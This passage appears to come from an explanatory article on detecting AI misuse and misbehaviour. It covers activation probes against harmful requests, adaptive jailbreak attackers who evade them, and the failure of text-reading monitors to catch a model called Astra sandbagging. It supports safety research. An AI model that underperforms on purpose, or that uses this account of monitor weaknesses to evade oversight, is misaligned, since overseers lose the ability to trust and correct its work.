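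Detecting misuse is easier than detecting a hidden hack in at least two ways. The evidence is usually in the user's text, and a company can collect labelled examples of harmful requests without knowing what a model was planning. False alarms are the difficult part, because requests for help with a cyberattack look very similar to legitimate work on defending computer systems. So Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary prompts the most weight when they set their thresholds.

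The probes were good enough to deploy, but the study left some problems with jailbreaks and long conversations unsolved, and the new designs didn't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them. These attackers are the nearest equivalent in the study to a model under training pressure, although they can change only the prompt, while training can also change the activations.

OpenAI measured Astra's monitorability only with monitors that read text, so its results don't show whether a probe would do better. A probe would be most useful to try on sandbagging, where the text monitors failed. Probes did badly in earlier experiments on models that sandbagged without mentioning it, but those models had learned to underperform through training, whereas Astra was following an instruction. Instructed sandbagging may be easier to detect from activations, but the probe might be detecting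 the instruction rather than the sandbagging.
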